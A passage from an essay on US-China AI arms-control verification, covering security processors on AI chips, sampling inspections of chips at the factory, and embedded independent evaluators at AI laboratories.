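The Chinese experts disagree about the rivalry. In her reply to Sisson, Xiao Qian uses Herz's account of the security dilemma and recommends rebuilding trust in small steps. Qi thinks the problem is worse than a security dilemma, because each country also wants to use AI to change the balance in its favour. If he is right, the dialogue could still prevent accidents but would not end the competition.

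*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a small security processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could prove certain facts about what the chip had done, or block forbidden uses, without showing an inspector everything else. This is the most direct attempt to avoid the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

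The main difficulty would be persuading a rival to trust the processor. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which the company denied building. China would be unlikely to trust a processor that the United States had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors on every chip, one designed by each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Neither country would then have to trust the other's processor, although both would have to trust the mechanism that compared the outputs.

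Inspectors would also need to check chips as they left the factory. If they examined one in 1,000 in detail, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips, but only a 10% chance if there were 100. Inspections at that rate might deter a country from building a large secret data centre, but they would offer little protection against the theft of a powerful model, which might require only one compromised chip. Governments would also have to find and register the many chips already made without such processors.

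**Evaluators in laboratories.** In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow cuts. The next month, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

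These evaluators can see unreleased models, which a satellite or a foreign spy might miss. A Chinese analyst would have some reason to believe them when they criticise their host, as METR did when it said that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating. Reassuring findings would be less convincing, because Americans had chosen the evaluators and an American company had cut the evidence. An official in Washington would have the same doubts about evaluators chosen by a Chinese company.

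The seismic project avoided this problem because scientists from both countries took part. A Chinese evaluator inside Anthropic, or an American one inside DeepSeek, would be more credible abroad but might learn enough to help a competitor copy a model or attack its maker. The two countries could begin with models that are already public. Americans can already test China's open-weight models, but American companies bar Chinese users from many of their best models. If those companies made an exception for agreed safety tests, experts from both countries could run the same tests on each other's models, compare the results, and at least find out whether they agreed on what a test had measured.
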